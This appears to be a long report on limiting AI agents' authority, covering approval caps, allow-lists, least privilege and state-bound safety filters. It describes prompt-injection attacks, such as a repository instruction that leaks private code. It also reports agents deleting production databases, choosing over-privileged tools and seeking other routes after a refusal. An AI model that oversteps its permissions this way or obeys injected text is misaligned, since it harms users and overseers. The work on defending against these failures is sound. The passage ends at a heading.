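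A cap also resolves a conflict with the government guidance, under which the agent should not decide when it needs approval. The payment software can block any refund above $50 that lacks a supervisor's approval, however confident the model is. The agent can then still ask about smaller refunds when it is unsure, but it cannot skip the approval required for larger ones.

A customer with a $200 claim might split it into five claims of $40, each small enough for the agent to pay on its own. Armesto and Kolb show that, for this reason, checking each step is not enough, and a sequence of actions also needs its own conditions. The shop could cap the total refunded on one order.

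The paper recommends measuring both how often the agent acts without authority and how often it escalates a case it could have handled. An agent that escalates everything scores perfectly on the first measure but is useless. The framework is still a proposal, and the paper reports no experiment. Both authors are executives at a company that develops agent software.

### Whether people really check

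The refund calculation assumed that a supervisor catches every invalid request and that the shop has enough supervisors. Both assumptions are in dispute.

MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology, reported that two US officials disagreed about how involved people should stay in agents' work at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture questioned whether agencies can keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to let the tools work and report back, under restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a human always has to be in the loop.

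The refund example illustrates Rojas's point about staff. If the shop receives 400 requests a day and 40 exceed the $50 cap, checking every request takes more than 33 hours of work, while checking only those 40 takes three hours and 20 minutes.

The other problem is that people approve by habit, which more staff would not solve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, in some cases because users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. These figures come from cases where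 something went wrong, so they don't show how often approval fails overall.

Usage data on experienced users are more encouraging. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), more experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from checking each action to watching the agent work. That can be sensible for edits to a draft, which take time and can be reversed. Watching would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

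A long record of approvals is also poor evidence that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. A tool that widened an agent's permissions after a hundred approvals might therefore be doing so because the user had stopped paying attention.

Inattention also changes the refund calculation. If the supervisor catches only half of the invalid requests, asking prevents half as much loss, so the refund amount above which asking is worthwhile doubles from about $50 to about $100. For small refunds, the shop may as well skip asking and save the supervisor's time. But inattention is a reason to add another safeguard, such as a delay, to irreversible deletions, because half of the bad requests would get through.

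Software can also review the requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between repeated prompts and automated review that they can't inspect. It also cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Automated review can reduce prompts, but it is a poor final check on the worst actions.

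Better-designed prompts should help as well. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys several designs already in use or proposed:

- The user approves a whole plan once, and not each step.
- The agent works freely in a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer, and asks only when an action would reach outside it.
- The user can edit a request as well as approve or reject it, for example by lowering a refund from $120 to $80.

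Approving a plan saves the user the most effort, but the details of the steps may change after approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action. The study also notes that agents tend to look for another route when a user refuses permission. If the user objected to the aim and not just the method, the refusal has to cover the other routes too.

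On this evidence, Rojas is right that a person cannot usefully check every step, and Phogat's rule makes most sense for the few steps that could do serious harm. At Anthropic's estimated rate of irreversible calls, that means about eight approvals per thousand calls, which is few enough for a person to read each request properly.

### What low agency costs

The main objection to all these restrictions is that they remove the reason for using an agent. An agent that follows a fixed workflow and asks before each step may be little more useful than a script with a chat interface.

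Developers describe this tension. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, each for about an hour. The developers ranked risks to their own products. Each then mapped the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce, and the controls against both.

Many of these controls made the product less agentic:

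| What developers constrained | Number of 35 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 15 | Replacing free choice of steps with a predefined workflow |
| Environment and tools | 8 | Giving each tool a narrow, specific purpose |
| Autonomy | 7 | Asking for confirmation before deleting a policy |
| Complexity of goals | 5 | Giving the agent easier problems |

Twelve developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and the agent's performance, and 22 mentioned engineering costs. One said of the agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". These counts show what developers mentioned in interviews, not how common each control is. All the developers worked for one company, and the researchers chose people who had experience dealing with risks.

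However, a limit makes an agent less useful only when it blocks useful actions. In the refund example, a $50 cap still lets the agent handle nine-tenths of the requests. A few of the developers used an even less restrictive control: they made the agent's actions reversible, which lets it keep working while reducing the harm from its errors. Feng and colleagues add that more autonomy does not by itself make a better agent, because accountability and cost matter as well as efficiency.

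This reply is weaker when the agent's value comes from unforeseen actions, such as the Anthropic incident agent's request for a code fix. The designer then has to compare that value with the worst the agent could do with the same freedom. Requiring approval for unforeseen actions keeps some of the benefit but delays them.

Seventeen of the developers interviewed also worried that the controls themselves were inconsistent, because many of them, such as a second model that checks the first, rely on language models too. One called this "introducing another point of failure". A fixed cap in the payment software avoids that problem.

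### Reducing agency inside the model

The limits so far restrict what an agent can do and leave the model as it is. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose to measure and reduce agency in the model itself. They use the word for a tendency in the system's behaviour, which they divide into three parts:

- Preference rigidity is how firmly the system keeps to the same preferences across tasks.
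- Independent operation is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions without asking.
- Goal persistence is how hard it keeps trying when it meets obstacles.

The PocketOS deletion shows why the last two matter. An agent with less persistence might have reported the credential mismatch and stopped.

The method uses the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers would train a probe, a simple statistical model, to recognise the pattern in these numbers that goes with, say, high persistence. A second probe would supply a direction in which to shift the numbers while the model runs, and software would adjust the shift until the first probe's reading reached a chosen target. The user would see a slider for each of the three parts. Earlier researchers built similar sliders for what a chatbot internally represents about its user, such as age or education.

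Boddy and Joseph argue that it would be harder for a system to disguise its internal state than its output. They also suggest that regulators could use the readings to set limits for particular industries, and that insurers could charge more for agents with high scores.

The paper proposes the sliders without testing them, so nobody knows yet whether they would work. A probe might detect something that only correlates with persistence in the training examples, and turning persistence down might also make the agent give up on legitimate work. The method needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have. It also doesn't change the agent's permissions, so an agent with every slider at its lowest setting could still delete a database on its first attempt.

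## Listing the actions the agent may take

Software can enforce an action envelope only if someone has written it down as a list. A well-written list prevents many ordinary errors, but it can still allow harmful combinations of individually harmless actions.

### Deny by default

A designer can list either the actions an agent may not take (a blocklist) or the actions it may take (an allow-list). With an allow-list, the software refuses everything else. Claude Code has a blocklist that covers curl and wget, two programs that download files from the internet, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. On its own, a blocklist like this would not stop an agent from downloading the same files with a few lines of Python.

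A gap is less dangerous in an allow-list than in a blocklist because it only stops the agent from doing something useful, rather than letting it do harm, and somebody usually notices the refusal. Gaps are common, even when software writes the rules. The same survey reports that a language model writing rules for AgentSpec, a system that enforces them on agents, missed nearly 30 per cent of the necessary constraints.

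Allow-lists tend to grant more than the task needs, because people rarely remove permissions that cause no trouble. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that build and test software, in which 99.8 per cent had more permissions than they needed. Starting from an empty list and adding what the task requires is easier than pruning a long list later.

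### Replacing general tools with narrow ones

An allow-list is of little use if it includes a general-purpose tool. A shell, for example, runs any command the agent gives it, so an entry for "run a command" permits almost everything. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a user asking a coding assistant to set up a popular Python project. An attacker has added a line to the project's description telling AI systems to download and run a program, and the assistant does so through its shell. If the assistant could only download projects, it might still try to follow the instruction, but it couldn't run the program.

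Listing the permitted shell programs helps less than it seems to, because a program may do more than its main task. For example, the Unix program "find" searches for files but can also delete the files it finds.

Each parameter of a narrow tool needs a type, a range and a set of permitted targets. Dehghantanha warns that ambiguous types can make a tool do things its designer did not intend. If a refund tool accepts "4500" without a unit, the agent may enter the amount in cents and the tool may pay it in dollars.

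Suppose the online shop's refund agent also answers questions about orders, and the shop has given it a login to the order database. It can run any command in SQL, the standard database language. Its work needs only three operations:

- "Look up order" takes an eight-digit order number and returns the items, the price and the delivery status.
- "Change address" takes an order number and a new address. The order must still be in the warehouse, and the address must be in a country the shop delivers to.
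- "Refund order" takes an order number and a whole number of cents, from one up to the price paid minus any earlier refund. Above $50, the payment software waits for a supervisor.

None of the three actions accepts a customer number. The shop's software identifies the customer from their login and rejects any order that belongs to someone else.

| Error the agent could make with the database login | What prevents it now |
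|---|---|
| Omits a condition from a command and changes the address on every order | "Change address" accepts one order number |
| Deletes a table it mistakes for a test copy | No operation deletes anything |
| Gets a digit wrong and opens a stranger's order | The software compares the order with the customer's login |
| Refunds $4,500 on a $45 order | The price paid is the maximum |
| Redirects a parcel that has already left | The order must still be in the warehouse |

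The agent can still send a parcel to the wrong flat, or refund a kettle that was never damaged. A list of permitted action types and ranges won't prevent these errors, because the actions are valid but their content is wrong.

Agents make the errors in the table even when nobody is attacking them. *LEANGUARD* (2026) ran unrestricted agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and used a language model to judge whether they broke the benchmark's rules. The judge flagged 9.7 per cent of the conversations. The rate was about 15 per cent for the two smallest models and between 5.1 and 7.6 per cent for the three larger ones. The offending calls included 268 on something the customer did not own, which a check against the customer's login would prevent. Another 551 were invalid. Nearly all of these were attempts by telecom agents to operate tools on the customer's own device,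 which an allow-list would refuse.

Narrow operations alone would not have prevented the 338 calls in which an agent changed something without the customer's confirmation. The shop's software would also have had to show the customer each change, such as a new address, and wait for a click. A rule about the order of steps can require this. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) treats such rules as a separate layer on top of a tool list, alongside limits on the arguments.

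The shop must also take away the agent's database login, because an agent that has both the login and the narrow operations may well choose the login. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studied how agents choose between tools with different privileges. Parkinson and colleagues report that, across its 544 scenarios, six of the 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 per cent of cases.

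### Permissions that last for one task

The check against the customer's login makes the agent's permission depend on the conversation it is having. This applies the more general least-privilege principle in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, under which permissions should follow the current task. An agent that needs more access must obtain explicit authorisation rather than inherit that access from the permissions it received at deployment.

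For the shop, one task is one conversation. When a customer logs in, the shop's software gives the agent a credential that names the customer and the three operations. The credential expires after 30 minutes, and the software cancels it sooner if the conversation ends. The operations reject any call without a valid credential, so an agent that later finds the credential in an old file, as the PocketOS agent found its token, cannot use it.

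The Consensus divides the work among several parties. The agent's developer ties permissions to the task, not to the agent's lasting identity. The organisation that deploys the agent decides which actions need fresh authorisation. The cloud provider supplies an isolated environment for the agent to run in.

An agent can get far more access than its task needs. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that a user connects to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. With an older type of access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two tools, both read-only. GitHub already offers apps a suitable token that covers named repositories and permissions and expires after an hour.

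The hard part is deciding which permissions a task needs. A conversation about an order has obvious boundaries, but "fix the failing build" may turn out to require access to a second repository. Software that estimates the permissions from the user's request can make them too narrow or too broad. Letting permissions expire also doesn't prevent errors during the task, however short the task is.

### Harmless actions in a harmful combination

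In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs reported an attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an AI assistant to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. There were good reasons to let the assistant read public issues, read the user's own code and write to public repositories. Reviewing these permissions one at a time would not have revealed the problem, because the leak required all three.

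The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". A designer can avoid it by removing any one of the three, or by ensuring that no single task has them all.

Combinations can also span several agents, as when Anthropic's incident agent used Slack to get a fix from an agent that could write code. Parisel's *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* tries to find such combinations before the agents are deployed. It measures how far apart two actions are in an organisation, works out which agents can influence each other, and then looks for dangerous pairs.

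Distance comes from a tree of the organisation's departments and resources. If D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth zero, the distance is

d = F × 2^−(2D+1),

where F is between 1 and 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Each level deeper divides the distance by four. In Parisel's worked example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, and F is 1.75 for the sensitive resources:

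| Smallest unit containing both resources | D | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 2 | 0.055 |
| Operations | 1 | 0.219 |
| The whole company | 0 | 0.875 |

One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. When they share a resource, Parisel measures the influence by the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. The influence counts as significant if this distance reaches a threshold the company has chosen.

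In one of his cases, a finance agent can write wire transfers and put approvals in a queue. An engineering agent can read the queue and the release manifest, which lists what goes into the next version of the software. The distance from the wire transfers to the manifest is 0.219, which equals the threshold in the example, so the finance agent has significant influence over the engineering agent.

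The system then has to pass three tests:

- No agent may span a distance of more than 0.5, counting the actions of every agent it can influence. Both agents pass, at 0.219.
- The company must have authorised each significant influence. In the example, it has.
- No agent may influence another whose access it can also approve, or the other way round. Here the system fails, because an approval in the queue opens access to the manifest.

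A review of either agent alone would have found nothing wrong. The company could fix the problem by giving the approval to someone else.

The method assumes a correct tree, labelled sensitive resources, and a record of which approvals open which resources. It ignores time and the order of actions and treats every message channel as two-way, so it will flag some combinations that cannot occur. Parisel has not tested it on a real organisation, and leaves the choice of thresholds and the precision of the warnings to future work.

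Distance in an organisation is also a doubtful measure of danger. Reading a database and deleting it have a distance of zero, because both actions concern the same resource. Two repositories in one GitHub account would probably be close together too, although the GitHub leak consisted entirely of copying from one to the other. Searching for agents that can influence their own approvers, or influence those whose access they approve, seems more useful than measuring distances, and a designer can do it by hand for a few agents.

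### Buying extra authority from a budget

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege" for agents whose needs change during a task. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, up to an outer limit its owner sets. Each borrowed permission uses units from a budget that refills steadily, and the software that issues credentials revokes all borrowed permissions if the budget runs out. A ceiling forbids certain combinations of permissions, however much of the budget is left.

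The price depends on the power of the permission and on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. In the paper's example, reading costs one unit a minute and writing costs three, before a multiplier of

1/(1 − φ),

where φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the agent's session already contains. The combination has three parts, much like the lethal trifecta: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that can send data out or change something. With one part the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The software refuses the third. Repeated requests cost more each time, and this surcharge fades once the agent stops asking.

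Suppose the agent's baseline includes reading public issues, which count as untrusted input. It has a budget of 600 units that refills at five a minute, and its user asks it to fix a failing build in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, because writing to a public repository adds an outside channel. If the agent borrows both permissions for 20 minutes, it uses 240 units. If it reads first, borrows the write permission only when it knows what to change, and returns both as soon as it finishes, it uses 93 units and holds the write permission for six minutes.

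The paper then simulates an attack like the one on GitHub. A hidden instruction makes the agent request one private repository after another, and the charge against its budget rises until the budget can't cover the ninth. When the budget runs out, the software withdraws all eight, but the agent has had each for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to copy it. The ceiling, rather than the budget, stops the leak by blocking the agent's attempt to post to a public repository. It also blocks a second attempt after the software has withdrawn the private repositories, because the agent may retain what it read.

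Elastic least privilege is a proposal that nobody has yet built and tested. The simulation only illustrates the rules, as Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge. The agent might ignore the prices, or save units by leaving its task unfinished. The budget and the ceiling would still hold, but only if the agent has no other route to the same resources and every tool is labelled correctly. The ceiling fails if a tool that can reach the internet is labelled as unable to.

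The ceiling would also block legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner grants an exception. Because a deletion or a leak can take seconds, the paper recommends either putting irreversible actions above the ceiling or requiring approval each time. The budget therefore works best for actions whose harm grows the longer the agent holds a permission.

### Experiments with and without enforcement

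An easier approach is to instruct the model in its prompt and enforce nothing. *ToolFence* (2026) measured how well this works against prompt injection. It compared undefended agents with agents that used one of two prompt-based defences. One repeats the user's request, and the other, "spotlighting", marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against one of the models tested.

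| Benchmark | No defence | Repeated request | Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% | 9.6% | 11.2% |
| ASB | 40.2% | 36.4% | 38.1% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% | 34.3% | 36.2% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% | 72.1% | 74.4% |

Neither defence changed the completion rate for ordinary tasks by more than about four percentage points. The prompts roughly halved the number of successful attacks on AgentDojo but made little difference on the other three benchmarks. They did worst in relative terms on AgentLAB, which uses attacks that unfold over many steps.

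More capable models do not solve the problem by themselves. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) gave agents built on four language models 100 harmless requests, each with five different injected attacks. On average, 90.55 per cent of the attacks succeeded when the agent chose its actions one at a time, and 79.05 per cent when it first wrote a plan. The more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate, which the study attributes to their skill at following complex instructions. The attacks were carefully crafted, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents misuse their tools in everyday work.

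Systems that control the agent's actions from outside do much better on attacks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* summarises three of them:

- RTBAS lets low-risk actions through and asks the user about risky ones. It prevented all targeted attacks in its tests and cost two per cent of the agent's usefulness.
- Fides labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and blocks untrusted data from reaching sensitive tools. It stopped every attack in its benchmark.
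- CaMeL checks before each tool call whether the data involved may go there. It achieved provable security on 77 per cent of the tasks in its evaluation.

Undefended agents also fail tasks, so the checks may not have caused all of the failures in the 23 per cent of tasks that the agent did not complete. In the *ToolFence* table, undefended agents completed only 62 to 72 per cent of ordinary tasks. The tests used different benchmarks and models, so their results cannot be used to rank the three systems.

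On this evidence, enforcement can stop most known injection attacks with a modest reduction in completed tasks. The evidence on honest mistakes is thinner, because attack benchmarks measure whether the agent followed an attacker's instruction, not whether it deleted the wrong volume while trying to help. Some of the same checks should prevent both, since an agent can't call a delete function it doesn't have, whatever its reason for trying. But a system that only tracks untrusted data would not stop an agent for misreading its user's request.

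### What current products let users restrict

Users of existing agents can already set many of these limits, though seldom in fine detail. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 16 let users set boundaries of some kind. Depending on the product, these cover:

- tools and commands
- files and directories
- network access
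- the machine or container where the agent runs
- code repositories and cloud resources
- credentials and access to outside services

Some products offer a single switch for everything, while others have one for each tool or directory. Google's Gemini CLI is the only product the survey names as distinguishing between values within a tool call. A shop that wants to cap refunds at the price paid would usually have to build that rule into its own refund tool.

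Default restrictions differ just as widely. OpenAI's Codex starts with network access off, while the coding tool Aider has no sandbox. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. The survey traces the deletion to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production during a development task.

In most products, an agent's permissions widen during a session and never narrow. Each click on "always allow" adds an entry to the list of permitted actions, and the product rarely shows the user how long that list has become. The survey identifies only two products, Cursor and OpenClaw, that offer any way to reduce an agent's scope, though it also notes that users can edit Claude Code's settings. Permissions that expire when the task ends would solve much of this problem without requiring users to remove them manually.

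### Actions nobody foresaw

Allow-lists are limited for open-ended work because nobody can write down in advance every action a useful agent will need. An agent fixing software finds new subproblems as it goes, and even its user could not have named them at the start.

An allow-list need not be complete if the agent can ask for what is missing and the organisation can accept the delay. The designer can also concentrate on actions that change something, since an agent can usually read data freely as long as it cannot send that data anywhere. The 338 unconfirmed changes in the *LEANGUARD* tests all involved kinds of action that a customer service department could have listed from the start.

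Frequent permission requests lead people to approve by habit. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, which Parkinson and colleagues cite as a sign that people grant broad access to get on with their work. If the same request keeps coming up, the owner can review it once and add the action to the list.

When an agent constantly needs a general tool, as a programming agent needs a shell, the designer can let it run any command inside a sandbox that holds a copy of the project and has no network connection. The list then covers only actions that cross the sandbox's boundary, such as downloading a package from an approved site or submitting a finished change for review. Anthropic reports that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox reduced its permission prompts by 84 per cent.

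This does not work when the useful actions are outside the sandbox, like the incident agent's request for a code fix. An organisation that wants such initiative has to leave some channels open, even though it cannot list everything that may come through them. It can still list what must never happen, such as a change to production that no person has reviewed, and enforce that ban at the production system.

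## Setting bounds on the state of the system

An allow-list filters commands by type and values, but whether a command does harm also depends on the state of the system when it arrives. Adding 20 litres to a tank is routine when the tank is half empty and causes a spill when it is full. The designer therefore also has to specify which states are acceptable, and software has to intervene early enough to keep the agent from moving the system out of them.

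### Braking distance and the safe set

Suppose an agent drives a delivery vehicle around a factory yard with a speed limit of 10 m/s. The brakes can slow the vehicle by at most 5 m/s every second. If the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and a wall is eight metres ahead, it will hit the wall whatever the agent does next, even though every command so far has obeyed the speed limit.

A vehicle moving at speed v with braking deceleration a takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed on the way is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a). With d as the distance to the wall, the state is safe only if

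d ≥ v²/(2a).

Travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s², the vehicle needs 10 metres to stop. If the brakes take half a second to act, it travels another five metres first and needs 15. If it is only eight metres from the wall, it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s even when the brakes act immediately.

The highest safe speed therefore depends on the distance. With the half-second delay it works out as follows:

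| Clear distance | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 5 m/s |
| 15 m | 10 m/s |
| 30 m | 15 m/s |
| 50 m | 20 m/s |

A fixed limit of 10 m/s is too high near the wall and needlessly low in an empty yard.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to checking a controller while it runs, distinguishes the allowable set from a smaller invariant set inside it. For the vehicle, the allowable set contains every state in which it has not hit the wall. The invariant set, which corresponds to the safe set here, contains only the states from which it can still stop in time. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) defines forward invariance as the property that a system that starts in the set stays in it.

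The safe set depends on the equipment and the surroundings. On a wet floor that halves the vehicle's deceleration to 2.5 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop instead of 15. If it drives onto a wet patch 20 metres from the wall, it leaves the safe set without changing its speed.

### Robots working beside people

Industrial robots that share a space with people already follow a rule of this form. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization, calls it speed and separation monitoring. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, took over its requirements. The robot has to keep a distance from any person that covers:

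- how far the person can walk while the robot reacts and stops
- how far the robot moves before it starts to brake
- how far it moves while braking
- an allowance for an outstretched arm and for errors in measuring both positions

If the system does not measure the person's speed, it usually assumes 1.6 m/s. A robot arm moving at 1 m/s might react in 0.1 seconds, brake to a stop in another 0.3 seconds, and need an allowance of 0.3 metres. The person could cover 0.64 metres in that time and the arm 0.25, so the two must stay about 1.2 metres apart. At 0.25 m/s, with the same braking force, the arm stops sooner and the distance falls to about 0.6 metres. The robot can therefore slow down as someone approaches and stop only if they come closer.

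More than half of the 1.2 metres comes from the person's movement, which the robot does not control. The bound therefore depends on the assumption that the person does not run. Every state bound depends on a similar assumption about the rest of the world.

### From a boundary to a limit on each command

Software needs more than the boundary to decide what to do with a particular command. Control engineers use a control barrier function, which measures how much room is left before the boundary. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) traces the idea to barrier functions, which engineers used to verify that a finished system stays safe. A control barrier function helps them design a controller that keeps the system safe.

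Suppose an agent fills a storage tank whose level, x, must not exceed 100 units. The room left is

h = 100 − x,

which is positive below the limit, zero at it and negative above it. To keep the level within the limit, it is enough that h never falls when it has reached zero. This is the idea behind Nagumo's theorem, which *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* uses to establish forward invariance. But a rule that applies only at the boundary would let the pump run at full power until the tank was full, and then require it to stop instantly.

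The barrier condition starts earlier. It limits how fast the room may shrink to a fixed fraction, α, of the room that remains:

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Whenever the level rises by one unit, the room shrinks by one, so dh/dt is −dx/dt. Substituting this and reversing the signs gives

dx/dt ≤ α(100 − x).

With α = 0.1 per minute, the agent may raise the level at these rates:

| Level | Fastest permitted rise per minute |
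|---|---|
| 50 | 5 units |
| 80 | 2 units |
| 95 | 0.5 units |
| 100 | 0 |
| 103 | The level must fall by at least 0.3 units |

Even if the agent always fills as fast as the rule allows, the remaining room only halves about every seven minutes. The level goes from 80 to 90, then to 95, and never reaches 100. The last row shows that the rule also brings the level back down if something pushes it over the limit.

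For systems with several variables, *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the condition as

∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

Here f(x) is how the state would change without any command, B(x)u is what the command u adds, and ∇h(x) converts the change in the state into a change in the room left. For h to be a control barrier function, every state must have at least one available command that meets the condition.

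A higher α lets the agent work faster near the limit but leaves less time to correct an error. At α = 0.5, a level of 80 may rise by ten units a minute. The choice of α also depends on how often the software checks the tank. If it checks every 15 minutes and holds the permitted rate in between, even α = 0.1 allows two units a minute at 80, and the level reaches 110 by the next check. To keep the level within the limit, the interval between checks must not exceed 1/α, which is ten minutes for α = 0.1 and two for α = 0.5.

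The choice of h needs care too. For the vehicle, the obvious measure is the distance to the wall, but this shrinks at the current speed whatever the agent does with the brakes at that instant. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* points out that the rate of change of h has to depend on the command, or the condition cannot constrain it. Subtracting the braking distance solves the problem. With h = d − v²/(2a), and ignoring the delay, the condition becomes

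acceleration ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

At 10 m/s, with α = 0.5 per second, it gives:

| Distance to the wall | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 40 m | Accelerate by up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 30 m | Hold its speed |
| 20 m | Must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 10 m | Must brake fully, at 5 m/s² |

### A filter that changes commands as little as possible

A safety filter between the agent and the equipment checks every command against the barrier condition. If the command meets the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the closest command that meets it. For example, at a level of 80, the filter passes a request to fill at one unit a minute but reduces a request for three units a minute to two.

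When several commands affect the same state, "closest" usually means the smallest sum of squared changes. If the agent asks for two units a minute from one pump and one from another, and the tank can take only two in total, the filter cuts each pump by half a unit. A single filter has to cover everything that fills the tank, because two agents with separate filters could each add two units a minute and together exceed the limit.

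The filter doesn't depend on why the agent chose a command, so it works equally well against a misread gauge, a hallucination or an attacker's instruction. But it should report each change to the agent, or the agent will plan as if the tank were filling at three units a minute.

Designers also have to decide when the filter should intervene. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) explains that filters built directly from an invariant set scale well but typically act only at the edge of that set. Barrier functions allow earlier, gentler intervention but are harder to construct. The paper combines the two by deriving the barrier function from the set, and one setting controls how aggressively the filter intervenes.

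A filter can keep a system safe but prevent it from completing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) considers controllers that would always reach their target without a filter. With a filter added, the system may settle in the wrong place, circle forever or drift away without limit. For example, a vehicle whose destination lies directly behind a wall may drive up to the wall and stay there. An agent stuck like this may keep sending the same command, so the software should hand the task to a person after a set time without progress.

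### What the filter has to know

The tank calculation depends on the software accounting for every flow into the tank, reading the level correctly and always being able to slow the filling enough. In practice, any of these conditions can fail.

An error in the model shifts the boundary. Suppose a leaking valve adds 0.3 units a minute that the filter's model leaves out. If the agent fills as fast as the filter allows, the level settles at 103, where the fall of 0.3 a minute that the filter requires cancels the leak. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* shows more generally that under disturbances the system stays within a somewhat larger set than the intended one. A designer who knows the largest likely leak can set the limit at 97, so that the level settles at 100. Wabersich and colleagues likewise guarantee their limits only for disturbances up to a known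 size.

A measurement error has a similar effect. If the gauge reads three units low, the true level can reach 103 while the filter receives a reading of 100. The same margin is enough if the error never exceeds three units.

No margin is enough if the equipment is too weak to keep the system safe. If the pump can only add liquid and nothing can drain the tank, the leak will eventually overfill it at any setting. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this conflict between safety and actuator limits, which can leave the filter with no command that satisfies both. The vehicle eight metres from the wall is in this position because it would have to brake at 6.25 m/s² and its brakes can manage only 5 m/s². For linear systems, in which changes are proportional to the state and the command, the paper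 derives tests that designers can run beforehand to find the region where the filter will always have such a command. Outside that region, the filter needs a fallback controller that takes the least bad action available.

### Flight envelope protection

Airliners have used state bounds for decades. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's or autopilot's inputs into electrical signals for the control surfaces. Airbus (2023) explains that the computers on its aircraft also keep the plane within preset limits in the baseline mode, called "normal law". One limit is on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

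According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) special conditions for the Airbus A350-900, the flight control system prevents the nose from rising more than 30 degrees or dropping more than 15, and the aircraft from rolling more than 67 degrees to either side.

On the Boeing 777, by contrast, the control wheel becomes much harder to turn when the pilot rolls past a preset bank angle, but a pilot who turns it harder can keep rolling.

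According to *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999), Airbus argues that hard limits let pilots get the most out of the aircraft more consistently, with less risk of over-controlling or overstressing it. Discussing the A350's limit on g-forces, the FAA adds that pilots accustomed to such a limit may feel freer to use full stick movement. It found no regulatory or safety reason to oppose the design. But the FAA also warns that envelope protection can restrict manoeuvrability and make an aircraft behave in unfamiliar ways, so its conditions require that the protection not interfere with manoeuvres needed in an emergency.

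The argument for an override is that the pilot may know something the computer doesn't. An AI agent may too, but the bound is meant for cases where the agent is wrong, and an agent that is confidently wrong would override it. A person with other information, such as an operator who can look at the tank, should therefore control the override.

Airbus aircraft also withdraw protections when their own systems are no longer reliable. *In-flight upset* (2011), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes how the A330 does this. After certain failures, the computers switch from normal law to "alternate law", which drops some protections, including the one against a high angle of attack. After further failures, they switch to "direct law", which has no protections and moves the control surfaces in proportion to the pilot's inputs. Withdrawing protections makes sense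 when a trained pilot is at the controls. But if the filter on the tank loses its gauge, it should give the agent less freedom, for example by closing the inlet until someone has checked the level.

### Qantas flight 72

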